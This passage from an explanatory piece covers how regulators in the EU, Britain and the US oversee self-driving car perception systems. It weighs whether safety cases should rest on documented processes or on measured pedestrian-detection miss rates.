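The EU regulation also gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. A developer could use a figure like this as the starting budget in Salay and colleagues' method. But the target covers the whole system, so the developer would still have to decide how much of it to give to perception.

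Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving car to be able to drive safely and legally without human control or monitoring. The government must publish safety principles intended to make these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It authorises vehicles, and a named company is responsible for how each one drives. The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents. In 2025, the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so the complete authorisation scheme was not yet in place in December 2026.

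Under US federal law, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve the vehicles before sale. Those standards have traditionally covered equipment and crash protection, not the accuracy of a self-driving car's perception. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes and can order recalls.

In California, companies need permission from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to test self-driving cars on public roads and separate permission to deploy them. Robotaxi companies that carry paying passengers also need a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission. The department can withdraw its permission, as it did from Cruise in October 2023 after one of the robotaxi company's cars dragged a pedestrian.

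### Who examines the training data

The requirements announced for the UN rules focus on the manufacturer's processes and the finished system. They do not include a separate inspection of training labels, although an auditor may ask how the manufacturer checks them. In the EU and Britain, an authority can also question the evidence of these checks before approval, especially if the manufacturer's argument depends on it. Under US federal law, officials would normally examine training data only after a crash or a suspected defect.

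Even before approval, an auditor is more likely to review the manufacturer's own checks than to relabel thousands of images. If the manufacturer reports that two people reviewed every label, the auditor can confirm that the reviews took place, but both reviewers may still have missed the same small, half-hidden pedestrians.

### Process and error rates

A common objection to safety cases is that they can document a careful process without proving a low error rate. Salay and colleagues give an example from the safety case framework of Aurora, a self-driving company. One of the framework's most detailed claims is that the engineering process is "appropriate for safety critical design". A company could support this claim with procedures and training records without measuring how often its detector misses a pedestrian.

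Defenders of safety cases can reply that a measured error rate is not enough either. It may be unreliable because the test data contains wrong labels, too few images of people at night, or images that developers have already used to improve the detector. Evidence about how the company collected and checked its data helps show whether the measurement is reliable. AMLAS requires the data to be sufficient to develop a safe model, but does not claim that good data guarantees one.

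Salay and colleagues respond to the objection by including the error rates in the argument. Their method links the crash limit to the miss rates mathematically and uses tests as evidence for those rates. When developers retrain the detector, they can retest the lowest-level claims and recalculate the rest. This is a substantial improvement over a list of procedures, but precise arithmetic can make weak assumptions look stronger than they are. For example, assuming that misses are independent can change the permitted miss rate by a factor of millions.

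Publishing a safety case also lets outsiders find such weaknesses. Because Borg and colleagues released detailed results, readers can see the changed limit on missed frames and the construction worker's high miss rate. But although SMIRK will never drive on a real road, its industry partners were so worried about liability that the project removed most records of who had contributed what.

Companies with cars on the road have more to lose from publishing their evidence, so a regulator or hired assessor may be the only outsider who sees it. The most useful evidence for that reviewer would be miss rates for each kind of road user, measured against independent labels, and the longest run of frames in which the detector missed someone in the car's path.
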